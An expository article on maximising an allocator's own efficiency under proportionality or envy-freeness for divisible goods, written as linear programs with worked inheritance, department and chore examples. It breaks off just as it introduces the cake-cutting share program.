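# Maximising an Allocator's Efficiency under Envy-Freeness or Proportionality: Divisible Resources and Linear Programming

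## The problem and its terms

Fair division is the study of how to share resources among people who value them differently. Most of its theory concerns only the people who receive something, but in many real cases somebody else divides the resources, such as a parent writing a will, a ministry funding schools or a company staffing its departments. This allocator keeps nothing and wants the division that is best by its own values, but it must give every recipient a share that the recipient considers fair. If every resource is divisible and values add up, the best fair division is the solution of a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

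### The allocator and the two tables of values

Bu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Division with Allocator's Preference*, call the party dividing the resources the *allocator* and the recipients *agents*. In their main example, a parent leaves several companies and several houses to two children. Both children prefer the companies because they expect companies to gain more in value than houses. The parent would rather give the companies to the elder child, whom the parent considers better at running them. In another example, a government distributes land, money and experienced teachers among schools. An established school may want land for a new campus and a new school may want the teachers, while the government's preferences come from its economic policy. Bu, Li and colleagues note that the same pattern occurs when a company assigns personnel or a conference assigns papers to reviewers.

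Such a problem needs two tables of numbers, each with a row for every agent and a column for every good. In the agents' table, the entry v_ij is *agent i's value* for good j, which is how much the whole of good j is worth to agent i. In the allocator's table, the entry u_ij is the *allocator's value*, which is how much the allocator values agent i having the whole of good j. Fairness depends only on the agents' values, and the allocator's success depends only on the allocator's values.

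An example from Bu and colleagues shows how far the agents' total value can diverge from the allocator's. Agent 1 values three items at 2, 1 and 0, and agent 2 values them at 0, 1 and 2. The allocator values them at 0, 2 and 1 if agent 1 receives them, and at 1, 2 and 0 if agent 2 does. If item 1 goes to agent 1, item 3 to agent 2, and item 2 to either, the agents' total value is 5, the maximum, and the allocator's is 2. Swapping items 1 and 3 raises the allocator's value to 4, its maximum, and lowers the agents' total to 1.

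The allocator's table needs a separate row for each agent. If the allocator cared about the goods but not about who held them, every row would be the same and all complete divisions would tie, leaving nothing to maximise. *Centralized Group Equitability and Individual Envy-Freeness in the Allocation of Indivisible Items* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies an allocator of this sort, such as a city council with one value for each housing unit. That allocator aims instead for balance between groups of agents.

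The u's can measure different things without changing the arithmetic. For Bu and colleagues, they are the allocator's estimate of what each good is worth to each agent. *Fair Division with Social Impact* (Flammini, Greco and Varricchio, 2024) gives the example of a government assigning green strategies to companies. The companies consider only profit, while the u's measure the benefit to society from lower emissions.

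### Shares and additive values

A *share* x_ij is the fraction of good j that goes to agent i, a number between 0 and 1. If the allocator hands out everything, the shares of each good add up to 1. An agent's *bundle* is all of its shares, and an *allocation* is the set of all agents' bundles. The *equal split*, which gives each of the n agents 1/n of every good, is always available.

Two assumptions turn shares into values. A fraction of a good is worth that fraction of the whole, so 0.4 of good j is worth 0.4 × v_ij to agent i. And values are *additive*, meaning that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts:

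agent i's value for its bundle = v_i1 x_i1 + v_i2 x_i2 + … + v_im x_im, for m goods.

Either assumption can fail. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025), a dissertation, gives the example of dog food, which is useful to somebody with a dog but only takes up space for somebody with a cat. The value of dog food depends on what else is in the bundle, so it is not additive. *Fair Allocation of Divisible Goods under Non-Linear Valuations* (2026) covers the other failure. Processing time, memory, bandwidth and research grants are all divisible, but their value need not grow in proportion to the amount. For example, half the memory a program needs to run may be worth nothing.

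Fractional shares can make sense even for goods that can't be physically divided, such as houses. *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation* (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973) lists three ways to justify them. The goods may be literally divisible. They may be so many and so small that together they behave almost like a continuous quantity. Or the allocator may hold lotteries, so that a share of 2/3 means a two-thirds chance of getting the whole good. With lotteries, the values become expected values, and an allocation that is fair before the draw can look quite unfair after it.

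Here is a small inheritance with three divisible goods and two children.

| | Farm | House | Savings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child 1's own value | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Child 2's own value | 5 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| Parent's value if child 1 has it | 6 | 7 | 3 | 16 |
| Parent's value if child 2 has it | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The parent judges allocations by what Bu and colleagues call the *allocator's efficiency*, the sum of u_ij × x_ij over all agents and goods. The parent places a higher value on giving each of the three goods to child 1, so the parent's favourite allocation gives child 1 everything, for an efficiency of 6 + 7 + 3 = 16. The equal split has an efficiency of 10, as does the allocation that maximises the *agents' total value*, the sum of the children's own values for what they receive. That allocation gives child 1 the house and child 2 the farm and savings, which is worth 5 +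 5 + 2 = 12 to the children and 7 + 1 + 2 = 10 to the parent.

### Proportional, envy-free, Pareto optimal

An allocation is *proportional* if each of the n agents gets at least 1/n of the total value it assigns to the resources. It is *envy-free* if no agent values another agent's bundle more than its own. Both tests compare only values assigned by the same agent, so making both children's values total 10 is just a convenience.

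Giving everything to child 1 is neither proportional nor envy-free. Proportionality requires child 2 to get a bundle they value at 5 or more, but theirs is worth 0. Child 2 also envies child 1, whose bundle they value at 10. The equal split satisfies both conditions because each child gets half of everything.

When the allocator hands out everything, envy-freeness implies proportionality. V_i(k) is agent i's value for agent k's bundle, and T_i is agent i's value for all the goods together.

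1. Envy-freeness means V_i(i) ≥ V_i(k) for every agent k.
2. Adding these n inequalities gives n × V_i(i) ≥ V_i(1) + V_i(2) + … + V_i(n).
3. The bundles together contain everything, so the right-hand side equals T_i, and V_i(i) ≥ T_i / n.

Step 3 fails if the allocator holds something back. Heilmann and Wintein's *No envy* gives the extreme case, in which the allocator throws the whole cake away and nobody envies anybody.

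With two agents, proportionality also implies envy-freeness. If agent i values their own share at half of T_i or more, they value the other share at no more than half, so they do not envy the other agent. The two tests are therefore equivalent for a parent with two children.

With three agents, an allocation can be proportional without being envy-free, because proportionality doesn't restrict how the goods an agent doesn't receive are divided among the others. In an example from *Fair Division of Indivisible Items*, agent 1 values three goods at 1, 2 and 0, agent 2 at 0, 1 and 2, and agent 3 at 2, 0 and 1. Agent 1 gets good 1, agent 2 gets good 2 and agent 3 gets good 3. The allocation is proportional because each agent values their own good at 1, a third of their total of 3. But agent 1 values agent 2's good at 2, agent 2 values agent 3's at 2, and agent 3 values agent 1's at 2, so each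 agent envies another.

These three agents could also do better by passing their goods around the circle, after which each would hold a good worth 2. An allocation is *Pareto optimal* if no other allocation is better for some agent and worse for none, so the starting allocation in the example is not Pareto optimal. Pareto optimality tests for waste by the agents' own values, not for fairness. For example, giving child 1 the whole inheritance is Pareto optimal, because any change would take away something that child 1 values.

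### What a linear program is

A *linear program* is the task of maximising a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. An expression is linear if it is a sum of variables, each multiplied by a fixed number, so it cannot contain squares of variables or products of two variables.

Two variables are enough for a picture. Weinstein and Zeckhauser describe an agency that must choose among public projects on a limited budget and can carry out any fraction of each. Take two of their projects. One brings a net benefit of 60 and costs 30, the other brings 100 and costs 40. Let x and y be the fractions of them that the agency carries out, and let the budget for the pair be 55. The agency then wants to

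maximise 60x + 100y, subject to 30x + 40y ≤ 55, with x and y each between 0 and 1.

With x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis, the limits on x and y form a square with sides of length 1. The budget line cuts off the square's top right corner, running from (0.5, 1) to (1, 0.625). The remaining five-sided figure is the *feasible region*, whose points are the plans that satisfy every constraint.

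Plans with equal benefit lie on a straight line, and the lines for higher benefits are parallel to it, further up and to the right. If the line moves outwards until it is about to leave the feasible region, the last point it touches is a corner.

| Corner (x, y) | Benefit, 60x + 100y |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 60 |
| (1, 0.625) | 122.5 |
| (0.5, 1) | 130 |
| (0, 1) | 100 |

The agency should carry out all of the second project and half of the first.

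No point inside the region gives a higher benefit than the best corner. Along any straight line through an inside point, the benefit changes at a constant rate, so in at least one direction it rises or stays level. Moving in that direction leads to an edge, and doing the same along the edge leads to a corner, without the benefit ever falling. Several plans can tie for best. If the first project's benefit were 75 instead of 60, the sliding line would be parallel to the budget line, and every point on that edge, including the corners at its two ends, would be a best plan with a benefit of 137.5.

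With more variables, the region becomes a flat-faced solid in many dimensions, but the same argument holds. The corners soon become too numerous to list, but Bu and colleagues rely on a known result that an algorithm can find an optimal corner in *polynomial time* whenever the program has an optimal solution. This means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input.

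### Where the ideas come from

Alan Taylor, in an introduction to Barbanel's *The Geometry of Efficient Fair Division*, traces the mathematical study of fair division to the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus in the early 1940s. Steinhaus asked how to extend divide-and-choose, where one person cuts a cake and the other picks a piece, to three people. His colleagues Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster found a method for any number of people. The guarantee in all this work was proportionality. In 1959 the physicist George Gamow and the mathematician Marvin Stern pointed out that divide-and-choose also ensures that neither person prefers the other's piece, and asked whether the same was possible for larger groups.

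Heilmann and Wintein found envy-freeness in a 1930 article by the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, who worked it out with graphs and equations. Economists usually credit the idea to Duncan Foley, in 1967. According to a story Tinbergen told later, he got it from his supervisor Paul Ehrenfest, who, when asked what is fair, said roughly that neither of us should want what the other has.

Picking the best among the fair allocations is a separate problem. Weinstein and Zeckhauser solved a version in 1973, maximising one person's value for their own share while each of the others gets at least a set fraction of what they think the whole is worth, a half with two people and a third with three. In the two tables, this corresponds to an allocator whose u's copy one agent's v's and are zero for everybody else. In *Optimal Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, Cohler, Lai and colleagues (2011) maximised the agents'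 total value among all envy-free divisions of a continuous resource, and used a linear program for the simplest kind of valuation. Their objective, the special case u = v, adds values from different people, so they first scaled every agent's value for the whole cake to 1 to make the sum meaningful. An allocator with its own table can skip this step because all the u's are its own and already on one scale.

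Bu and colleagues first separated the u's from the v's in 2023. Most of their paper is about goods that cannot be split, where the problem is much harder. They cover divisible goods in a few lines of an appendix, observing that the fairness conditions and the allocator's efficiency are linear in the shares.

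## Writing the linear program

Written out in full, the linear program from the appendix remark of Bu and colleagues has one variable, x_ij, for each agent's share of each good, so n agents and m goods give n × m variables. The u's and v's are constants that the allocator knows in advance.

### The objective and the supply of goods

The first line is the allocator's efficiency:

maximise Σ_i Σ_j u_ij x_ij.

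Σ_i sums over all agents i, and Σ_j sums over all goods j. The expression is linear because each share appears once, multiplied by a fixed number.

The next lines stop the allocator from handing out more than it has. Each good gets one *supply constraint*,

Σ_i x_ij = 1 for every good j,

and no share may be negative. Aumann, Dombb and Hassidim (2012), in *Computing Socially-Efficient Cake Divisions*, use nearly the same program to make the worst-off person's value as large as possible, and they explain their supply constraint as a ban on giving away more than 100% of anything. The program needs no separate rule to keep shares at or below 1, because non-negative numbers that add up to 1 cannot exceed it.

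The program so far has no fairness constraints, so it can be solved by hand. The allocator gives each good to the agent for whom the allocator's own value is highest, as Flammini and colleagues observe for whole goods. In the inheritance example, child 1 gets everything.

### Two ways to write fairness

Let M be the set of all goods, so that v_i(M) is agent i's value for everything together (T_i in the earlier proof). Proportionality takes one constraint per agent:

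Σ_j v_ij x_ij ≥ v_i(M)/n for every agent i.

The left side, agent i's value for its own bundle, is linear in the shares, and the right side is a number the allocator can work out in advance.

Envy-freeness compares two bundles, both at agent i's values. Agent i's value for agent k's bundle is Σ_j v_ij x_kj, with i's values and k's shares. Subtracting it from agent i's value for its own bundle gives

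Σ_j v_ij (x_ij − x_kj) ≥ 0 for every agent i and every other agent k.

Each envy-freeness constraint includes two agents' shares, but it is still linear because it only adds and subtracts them and never multiplies one by the other. Requiring agent i's value for its own bundle, divided by its value for agent k's bundle, to be at least 1 is equivalent whenever the second value is positive, but a ratio of variables is not linear. Multiplying both sides by the second value gives the linear form.

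Here are the two programs in full.

| | Proportional program | Envy-free program |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise | Σ_i Σ_j u_ij x_ij | Σ_i Σ_j u_ij x_ij |
| Supply, for every good j | Σ_i x_ij = 1 | Σ_i x_ij = 1 |
| Fairness | Σ_j v_ij x_ij ≥ v_i(M)/n for every agent i | Σ_j v_ij (x_ij − x_kj) ≥ 0 for every agent i and every other agent k |
| Shares | x_ij ≥ 0 | x_ij ≥ 0 |
| Number of fairness constraints | n | n(n − 1) |

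*Computing Welfare-Maximizing Fair Allocations of Indivisible Goods* (Aziz, Huang and colleagues, 2020) gives the same pair of programs for goods that must stay whole, with variables that can only be 0 or 1 and the agents' total value as the objective. The envy constraints have to cover ordered pairs, since agent 1 can envy agent 2 without agent 2 envying agent 1. With 50 agents, there are 2,450 envy constraints and 50 proportionality constraints. In the paper's timing tests, the envy-free version took longer to solve.

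All the fairness constraints use "at least" rather than "more than", so an agent who values its own bundle and another's equally counts as free of envy. This is the usual definition, and linear programming also requires non-strict inequalities. If child 2 had to get strictly more than 5, there might be no best allocation, because the parent could always do slightly better by moving child 2 closer to 5. An allocator that wants a margin can add one, for example by requiring 55% of each agent's total instead of 50%, but then a solution may not exist, since two agents with identical values cannot both get 55%.

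### Why a solution always exists

Both linear programs always have a feasible solution, because the equal split, where every x_ij equals 1/n, satisfies all their constraints.

1. Supply: the n shares of each good add up to n × 1/n = 1.
2. Proportionality: agent i's bundle is worth Σ_j v_ij/n, which is exactly v_i(M)/n.
3. Envy-freeness: x_ij − x_kj = 1/n − 1/n = 0 for every good, so each constraint reads 0 ≥ 0.

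The argument works whatever the agents' values are. Cohler and colleagues call such a division, in which every agent values every bundle at exactly 1/n of the total, a *perfect allocation*. Bu and colleagues point out that it is also fair by the allocator's own values, so an allocator that wanted only fairness by both sets of values could use this division.

When goods are indivisible, an envy-free or proportional allocation may not exist. Aziz and colleagues generated 900 random problems with two to seven agents and as many goods as agents. Only 11.2% had an envy-free allocation, and 71.3% had a proportional one.

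All shares lie between 0 and 1, so the feasible region is bounded, and a linear program with a bounded region and at least one feasible point has an optimal solution. The number of variables and constraints grows polynomially with the number of agents and goods, so the standard algorithms apply. Bu and colleagues conclude that linear programming solves the divisible problem exactly, rather than approximately, in polynomial time under either fairness rule. When all the values are rational, the shares at an optimal corner of the feasible region are rational too, because they solve a system of linear equations with rational coefficients.

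The equal split also gives a lower bound of 10 on the parent's optimum, because it is worth 10 to the parent.

### The inheritance in numbers

With F, H and S for the farm, the house and the savings, the parent's program has six variables:

maximise 6x_1F + 7x_1H + 3x_1S + x_2F + x_2H + 2x_2S

subject to

- farm: x_1F + x_2F = 1
- house: x_1H + x_2H = 1
- savings: x_1S + x_2S = 1
- child 1: 4x_1F + 5x_1H + x_1S ≥ 5
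- child 2: 5x_2F + 3x_2H + 2x_2S ≥ 5
- all six shares ≥ 0.

At the optimum, which a later section derives by hand, child 1 gets the house and 40% of the farm. Child 2 gets the other 60% of the farm and all the savings. The allocation satisfies every constraint:

| Constraint | Value at the optimum | Required |
|---|---|---|
| Farm | 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 | 1 |
| House | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 |
| Savings | 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 |
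| Child 1 | 4 × 0.4 + 5 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 6.6 | at least 5 |
| Child 2 | 5 × 0.6 + 3 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 5 | at least 5 |

No share is negative. The parent's efficiency is 6 × 0.4 + 7 × 1 + 1 × 0.6 + 2 × 1 = 12, compared with 16 without the fairness constraint and 10 for the equal split.

With two agents, the envy-free program must give the same answer as the proportionality program, and it does. Child 1 values its own bundle at 6.6 and child 2's at 3.4. Child 2 values both bundles at 5, so its envy-freeness constraint holds with equality. This is typical, since the parent would rather give child 1 more and only that constraint prevents it.

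The fairness constraints don't include the parent's values, so an allocator with different aims can use the same constraints and change only the objective in the first line. If the parent instead wanted to maximise the children's total value, the solution would give the rest of the farm to child 2, and the children would value their own bundles at 5 and 7.

In *Fair Division via the Cake-Cutting Share*, Bai, Munagala and colleagues (2025) define an agent's *envy-free share* as the highest value it could get if it chose the division itself and had to ensure that no other agent envied it. They too compute this with a linear program. Child 1's envy-free share is 6.6, which it gets in the parent's optimum. Child 2's is 7, which it gets when the objective is the children's total value. No allocation gives both children these amounts, because child 1 can get 6.6 only if child 2 gets 5.

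### Three departments, two answers

The choice between the two fairness rules starts to matter with three agents. Suppose a company divides three goods, A, B and C, among three departments.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department 1's own value | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Department 2's own value | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Department 3's own value | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Company's value if department 1 has it | 10 | 1 | 1 |
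| Company's value if department 2 has it | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Company's value if department 3 has it | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Each department's own values add up to 1, so proportionality requires each to get a bundle it values at 1/3 or more. The company's favourite allocation gives A to department 1, B to department 2 and C to department 3, for an efficiency of 10 + 3 + 3 = 16. The departments value these bundles at 1, 0.4 and 1. All three values are above 1/3, so the proportional optimum is also 16.

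But department 2 values department 1's bundle at 0.6 and its own at 0.4. The envy constraint that this allocation breaks is

0.6x_2A + 0.4x_2B ≥ 0.6x_1A + 0.4x_1B,

where C has dropped out because department 2 has no use for it.

Department 2 already has all of B, so the only remedy is to take some of A from department 1. Suppose a fraction t of A moves from department 1 to department 2. The constraint becomes 0.6t + 0.4 ≥ 0.6(1 − t), which holds once t is at least 1/6. Each unit of A moved lowers the company's value by 10 − 4 = 6, so moving 1/6 of a unit lowers it by 1. Giving part of A to department 3 would also reduce the envy, but it would lower the company's value by more (10 − 1 = 9 per unit) and reduce the envy only half as much, because department 2's bundle wouldn't grow.

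The envy-free optimum therefore gives department 1 5/6 of A, department 2 1/6 of A and all of B, and department 3 all of C. Its efficiency is 10 × 5/6 + 4 × 1/6 + 3 + 3 = 15. To check all six envy constraints, compare each department's value for its own bundle with the other two entries in its row:

| | Department 1's bundle | Department 2's bundle | Department 3's bundle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to department 1 | 5/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
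| Value to department 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Value to department 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When the allocator hands out everything, every envy-free allocation is also proportional, so the envy-free optimum can never be higher than the proportional optimum.

The program the company should use depends on what the departments are entitled to complain about. In the proportional solution, department 2 gets more than a third of what it thinks everything is worth, which may be enough if it never learns what the others got. If the bundles are public, it will see that it would prefer department 1's. Removing that envy reduces the company's value by 1 out of 16.

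### Which numbers can be rescaled

Each fairness constraint contains only one agent's values, so the unit that agent uses doesn't affect it. If child 2 reported 50, 30 and 20 instead of 5, 3 and 2, its constraint would be 50x_2F + 30x_2H + 20x_2S ≥ 50, and dividing both sides by 10 gives the original constraint. One child can therefore answer in dollars and the other in points out of 100. Similarly, Bai and colleagues prove for their shares that multiplying an agent's values by a positive number multiplies that agent's share by the same number and doesn't change the other agents' shares.

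This is an advantage of the two rules. In *On Maxsum Fair Cake Divisions*, Brams, Feldman and colleagues point out that envy-freeness does not require comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Aziz and colleagues consider comparisons within one agent more meaningful than comparisons between agents, and they chose their fairness rules for that reason.

The allocator's table can be rescaled less freely. Multiplying the whole table by a positive number changes only the size of the objective, but multiplying a single row can change the answer, because the objective adds the rows together. Suppose the parent wrote down its values for child 2 in a different currency, so that the row read 8, 8 and 16 instead of 1, 1 and 2. The linear program would then give the house to child 1, and the farm and savings to child 2. By the parent's real values this allocation is worth 10, which is 2 less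 than the best fair allocation. The mistake would be easy to miss because both children would still have fair shares.

Adding the same amount to a whole column of the allocator's table is harmless. The shares of each good add up to 1, so the objective rises by that amount whatever the allocation. Only the differences within a column count. The parent values child 1 having the farm, the house and the savings at 5, 6 and 1 more than child 2 having them, and its efficiency is

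4 + 5x_1F + 6x_1H + x_1S,

where 4 is what the parent gets if child 2 takes everything. At the optimum this is 4 + 2 + 6 = 12, as before.

If all the rows are the same, every difference is 0 and the objective is constant, so a solver will return the first fair allocation it reaches. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the city council wants balance between groups. The program can include this as a constraint rather than in the objective, by requiring that each group receive the same value per member, measured by the council's values. For divisible goods, this condition is a linear equation, and the equal split satisfies it.

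### Whether to allow leftovers

Cohler and colleagues write the supply constraint with "at most 1" instead of "equal to 1", which lets the allocator throw things away. This might help when the allocator can't give a good to the agent who values it most without causing envy, since destroying part of the good could then be more efficient.

If none of the allocator's values is negative, it never does better by leaving part of a good unused. If a fair allocation leaves a fraction d_j of good j unused, the allocator can give each of the n agents d_j/n of it. Each agent's values for all the bundles then rise by the same amount, so no new envy appears. No agent's value for its own bundle falls, so a proportional allocation stays proportional. The allocator's efficiency rises by d_j/n times the sum of its values in column j, which is zero or more. Brams and colleagues use this step in a proof about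 the agents' total value, and it also works for an allocator with its own table.

In the proportional program, the leftovers could go to any agent, since giving one agent more does not reduce what the others receive. The envy-free program requires dividing them equally, because giving a leftover piece to one agent could make another envious.

The argument depends on agents being able to take a little of everything. Arzi, Aumann and Dombb (2011), in *Throw One's Cake — and Eat It Too*, show what happens when each person must receive a single connected piece. Alice likes all of a cake equally, while Bob cares only about a thin line of candies across the middle. Any cut away from the middle makes one of them envious, so the only envy-free division of the whole cake cuts through the candies and gives each person half of what they want. Throwing away a small slice at Bob's end allows the cut to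 move to just before the candies. Bob then gets all of them, and Alice still sees two pieces of the same size. The total value rises from 1 to almost 1.5. If Alice could take a separate piece, she and Bob could split the discarded slice equally without creating envy, but it lies at the far end of the cake and can't be joined to her piece. Arzi and colleagues prove that discarding cake never raises the total value in this way when people can receive several separate pieces, and the linear program for divisible goods doesn't require pieces to be connected.

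Even so, "equal to 1" is the safer way to write the constraint. If the allocator's values for some good are all zero, a solver using "at most 1" can leave that good unused without lowering the objective, even if the agents want it. The resulting allocation could be envy-free and still give some agents less than their proportional share.

Whether the allocator may discard goods can matter when some of its values are negative. Suppose that two agents both want a single good, and that the allocator's value is 1 if agent 1 has it and −3 if agent 2 does, perhaps because agent 2 would do harm with it. Envy-freeness requires equal shares. If the allocator must hand out the whole good, each agent gets half and the efficiency is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. If it may discard the good, it can give out nothing without causing envy, and the efficiency is 0. Under proportionality, it cannot discard the good because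 each agent must still receive half.

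## Which fairness rules and values keep the program linear

An allocator can replace proportionality or envy-freeness with another fairness rule and keep the program linear if it can write the rule as a finite list of linear equations and inequalities in the shares, with coefficients it knows in advance. The list may also use extra variables, if they too appear only in sums with fixed coefficients.

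If two allocations satisfy a linear inequality, so does their average, which gives each agent the average of its two shares of every good. A rule therefore cannot be linear if two allocations satisfy it but their average does not. Pareto optimality is one such rule. Giving the whole inheritance to child 1 is Pareto optimal, and so is giving it all to child 2. The average of these two allocations is the equal split, which each child values at 5. It is not Pareto optimal, because the parent's best fair allocation gives the children values of 6.6 and 5. The allocator therefore can't add Pareto optimality to the program as another linear constraint.

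### Rules that pass the test

Agents may have unequal claims. If agent i is entitled to a fraction w_i of the whole, and these fractions add up to 1, proportionality becomes

Σ_j v_ij x_ij ≥ w_i v_i(M) for every agent i.

For envy-freeness, each agent compares bundles per unit of entitlement:

Σ_j v_ij (x_ij/w_i − x_kj/w_k) ≥ 0 for every agent i and every other agent k.

Giving agent i the fraction w_i of every good satisfies both. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, let the claims differ from good to good. Their motivating example is a pool of computing resources to which agent i contributed a fraction w_ij of resource j. Each agent must value its allocation at least as much as its own contribution, and at least as much as agent k's allocation after k's share of each resource j is scaled by w_ij/w_kj. These ratios are constants, so the constraints remain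 linear when values are additive.

An allocator may also tolerate a little envy. Brams and colleagues define an allocation as ε-envy-free if no agent values another's bundle at more than ε above its own, which only changes the right-hand side of the constraint:

Σ_j v_ij (x_ij − x_kj) ≥ −ε.

With ε = 0.1, the company in the three-department example needs to move only 1/12 of good A to department 2 instead of 1/6, which raises its efficiency from 15 to 15.5. The slack ε is measured in each agent's own units of value, so the same ε is a larger concession from an agent whose values add up to 1 than from one whose values add up to 100.

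Another way to relax fairness is to guarantee each agent a fraction α of its proportional share:

Σ_j v_ij x_ij ≥ α v_i(M)/n.

At α = 0 the agents have no protection, and at α = 1 the rule is ordinary proportionality. The section on the cost of fairness covers how the allocator's efficiency changes in between. The proportionality rule stays linear even if α is a variable, because α multiplies a constant. The corresponding rule for envy, Σ_j v_ij (x_ij − α x_kj) ≥ 0, is linear only if the allocator fixes α first, since otherwise α x_kj would be a product of two variables.

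So far, fairness has depended only on the agents' values. An allocator may also want the division to look fair by its own. Bu and colleagues call an allocation *doubly envy-free* if it is envy-free by both tables, which adds a second set of constraints with u in place of v:

Σ_j u_ij (x_ij − x_kj) ≥ 0.

The rule makes sense only if the u's estimate what the goods are worth to the agents, rather than something else, such as lower emissions. The equal split is doubly envy-free, so a solution always exists. In the inheritance example, the extra constraints do not lower the optimum. By the parent's estimates, child 1's bundle at the optimum is worth 9.4 to child 1 and the other bundle 6.6, while child 2's bundle is worth 2.6 to child 2 and the other 1.4. The company's proportional optimum of 16 violates envy-freeness by both department 2's table and the company's, since the company values B in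 department 2's hands at 3 but would value A there at 4.

Bu and colleagues also consider more than two tables, for example when a government consists of several parties. With whole goods, as few as three tables can make it impossible to avoid envy, even if each agent ignores one good in the other's bundle. In their example with two agents and three goods, every division leaves an agent envious in this sense by at least one table. With divisible goods, each new table adds linear constraints that the equal split satisfies.

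Finally, an allocation is *equitable* if all agents get the same value, each by its own judgement:

Σ_j v_ij x_ij = Σ_j v_kj x_kj for every pair of agents i and k.

Unlike the other rules, equitability compares numbers from different agents, so the allocator should first scale all agents' values to the same total. The equal split is then equitable. Without the scaling, an agent could lower its own share just by reporting its values in smaller units, such as cents instead of dollars.

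The values in the inheritance example already have equal totals of 10. Under every rule in this table, the parent's best allocation gives child 1 the house and child 2 the savings, and only the division of the farm changes from rule to rule.

| Rule | Child 1's share of the farm | Child 1's value | Child 2's value | Parent's efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional, envy-free or doubly envy-free | 0.40 | 6.6 | 5 | 12 |
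| Child 1 entitled to 40%, child 2 to 60% | 0.20 | 5.8 | 6 | 11 |
| Envy of up to 1 allowed | 0.50 | 7 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 80% of the proportional share | 0.60 | 7.4 | 4 | 13 |
| Equitable | 0.22 | 5.89 | 5.89 | 11.11 |

### Burdens

When the allocator divides tasks that nobody wants, the v's are negative and the constraints stay the same. Proportionality then means that no agent bears more than 1/n of what it considers the total burden. The equal split still satisfies both rules.

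The supply constraint must now require the shares of each task to sum to exactly 1. If they could sum to less, leaving every task undone would count as fair, since nobody would have any work to do or envy anyone, and an allocator that gains little from the work might choose that outcome.

Suppose a manager divides night shifts and paperwork between two workers. Worker 1 values them at −6 and −4, and worker 2 at −8 and −2. The manager values the work at 5 and 4 if worker 1 does it, and at 2 and 3 if worker 2 does. The manager would like worker 1 to do everything, for an efficiency of 9, but fairness limits worker 1 to half of its total burden of 10. In the most efficient fair division, worker 2 does all the paperwork and a sixth of the night shifts, and the efficiency is 7.5.

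Burdens are harder to divide fairly than goods if the division must also be Pareto optimal. For divisible goods, maximising the product of the agents' values gives an allocation that is both envy-free and Pareto optimal, and a computer can find it in polynomial time. For burdens, the 2019 survey *Developments in Multi-Agent Fair Allocation* reported important gaps in what was known about how hard it is to find such an allocation. The allocator's program avoids this problem because it doesn't require Pareto optimality.

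### Equal values or no envy

Equitability alone does not guarantee the agents any minimum value. Suppose agent 1 values two goods at 9 and 1, and agent 2 values them at 1 and 9. The allocator gets 1 for each good that goes to the agent who wants it less, and 0 otherwise. Its best equitable allocation gives each agent the good it values at 1, for an efficiency of 2, but each agent then envies the other. Under envy-freeness, the allocator can get at most 1, which an equal split achieves. An allocator with its own table should therefore combine equitability with one of the other rules.

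Brams and colleagues prove that when the objective is the agents' total value (u = v), the best equitable division never has a higher total than the best envy-free one. With two agents, this holds because they could swap bundles if an equitable division gave each less than half of their total value. Both would then get more than half, still in equal amounts. So the best equitable division gives both at least half, which makes it envy-free too.

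With three agents, the best equitable division can cause envy. In an example from Brams and colleagues, restated here in terms of goods, agents 1 and 2 each value good P at 0.8 and good Q at 0.2, while agent 3 values Q at 1 and P at 0. The best equitable division gives each agent a value of 5/11, for a total value of about 1.36. Agent 3 holds 5/11 of Q, and if agent 2 holds the other 6/11, agent 3 envies agent 2. Giving Q to agent 3 and splitting P equally between the other two is envy-free and has a total value of 1.8.

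The general proof turns the best equitable division into a market.

1. Let q be the value that every agent gets in the best equitable division, so the total is nq. Treat each agent's bundle as a single new good, and give each agent 1/n of a unit of artificial money to buy fractions of these goods.
2. A known theorem about such markets says that there are positive prices p_1, …, p_n, adding up to 1, at which the agents spend all their money and buy everything, and each agent buys only goods that give it the most value for money.
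3. Let r_i be the most value that agent i can get per unit of money. Agent i spends 1/n, so its purchases are worth r_i/n to it. Every other agent also spent 1/n, so agent i values what that agent bought at r_i/n or less. The market's outcome is therefore envy-free.
4. Agent i could have spent its money on its own old bundle, which is worth q to it and costs p_i. So r_i is at least q/p_i, and agent i ends up with at least q/(n p_i).
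5. The new total is at least (q/n) × (1/p_1 + … + 1/p_n). The prices add up to 1, so the sum in brackets is smallest when they are all 1/n, and it then equals n². The new total is therefore at least nq.

Step 4 relies on the total being computed from the agents' own values. If the allocator has a separate u-table, the step does not apply to the allocator's efficiency, and the inequality can be reversed, as the example at the start of this discussion shows.

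An allocator may reasonably prefer a division with a lower total. Brams and colleagues describe a cake that two agents value evenly throughout, while a third values each point in proportion to its distance from the left end. The envy-free division with the highest total cuts the cake into equal thirds and gives the third agent the right-hand one. The agents' values are 1/3, 1/3 and 5/9, for a total of about 1.22. One of the best equitable divisions is also envy-free and gives each agent about 0.39, for a total of 1.17. Cutting the cake into equal thirds raises the total by only 4%, but it gives the third agent 67% more than either of the others. Brams and colleagues find the equitable division more attractive here. Both rules are linear, so an allocator can solve both programs and see how much equality would lower the total before choosing.

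### The cake-cutting share

Proportionality can guarantee very little when agents want different goods. If each of n agents wants a different good, each agent's proportional share is only 1/n of a good that nobody else wants. Bai and colleagues propose a larger guarantee, the *cake-cutting share*, which takes the other agents' values into account.

Agent i divides the goods into n bundles, knowing what the others want. The other agents choose first, and agent i gets the remaining bundle. To be sure of keeping a particular bundle, agent i must divide the goods so that every other agent likes each of the other bundles at least as much. Agent i's cake-cutting share, c_i, is the most value it can get from such a bundle.

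Bai and colleagues show that c_i is the solution of a small linear program, in which y_j is the fraction of good j in agent i's bundle:

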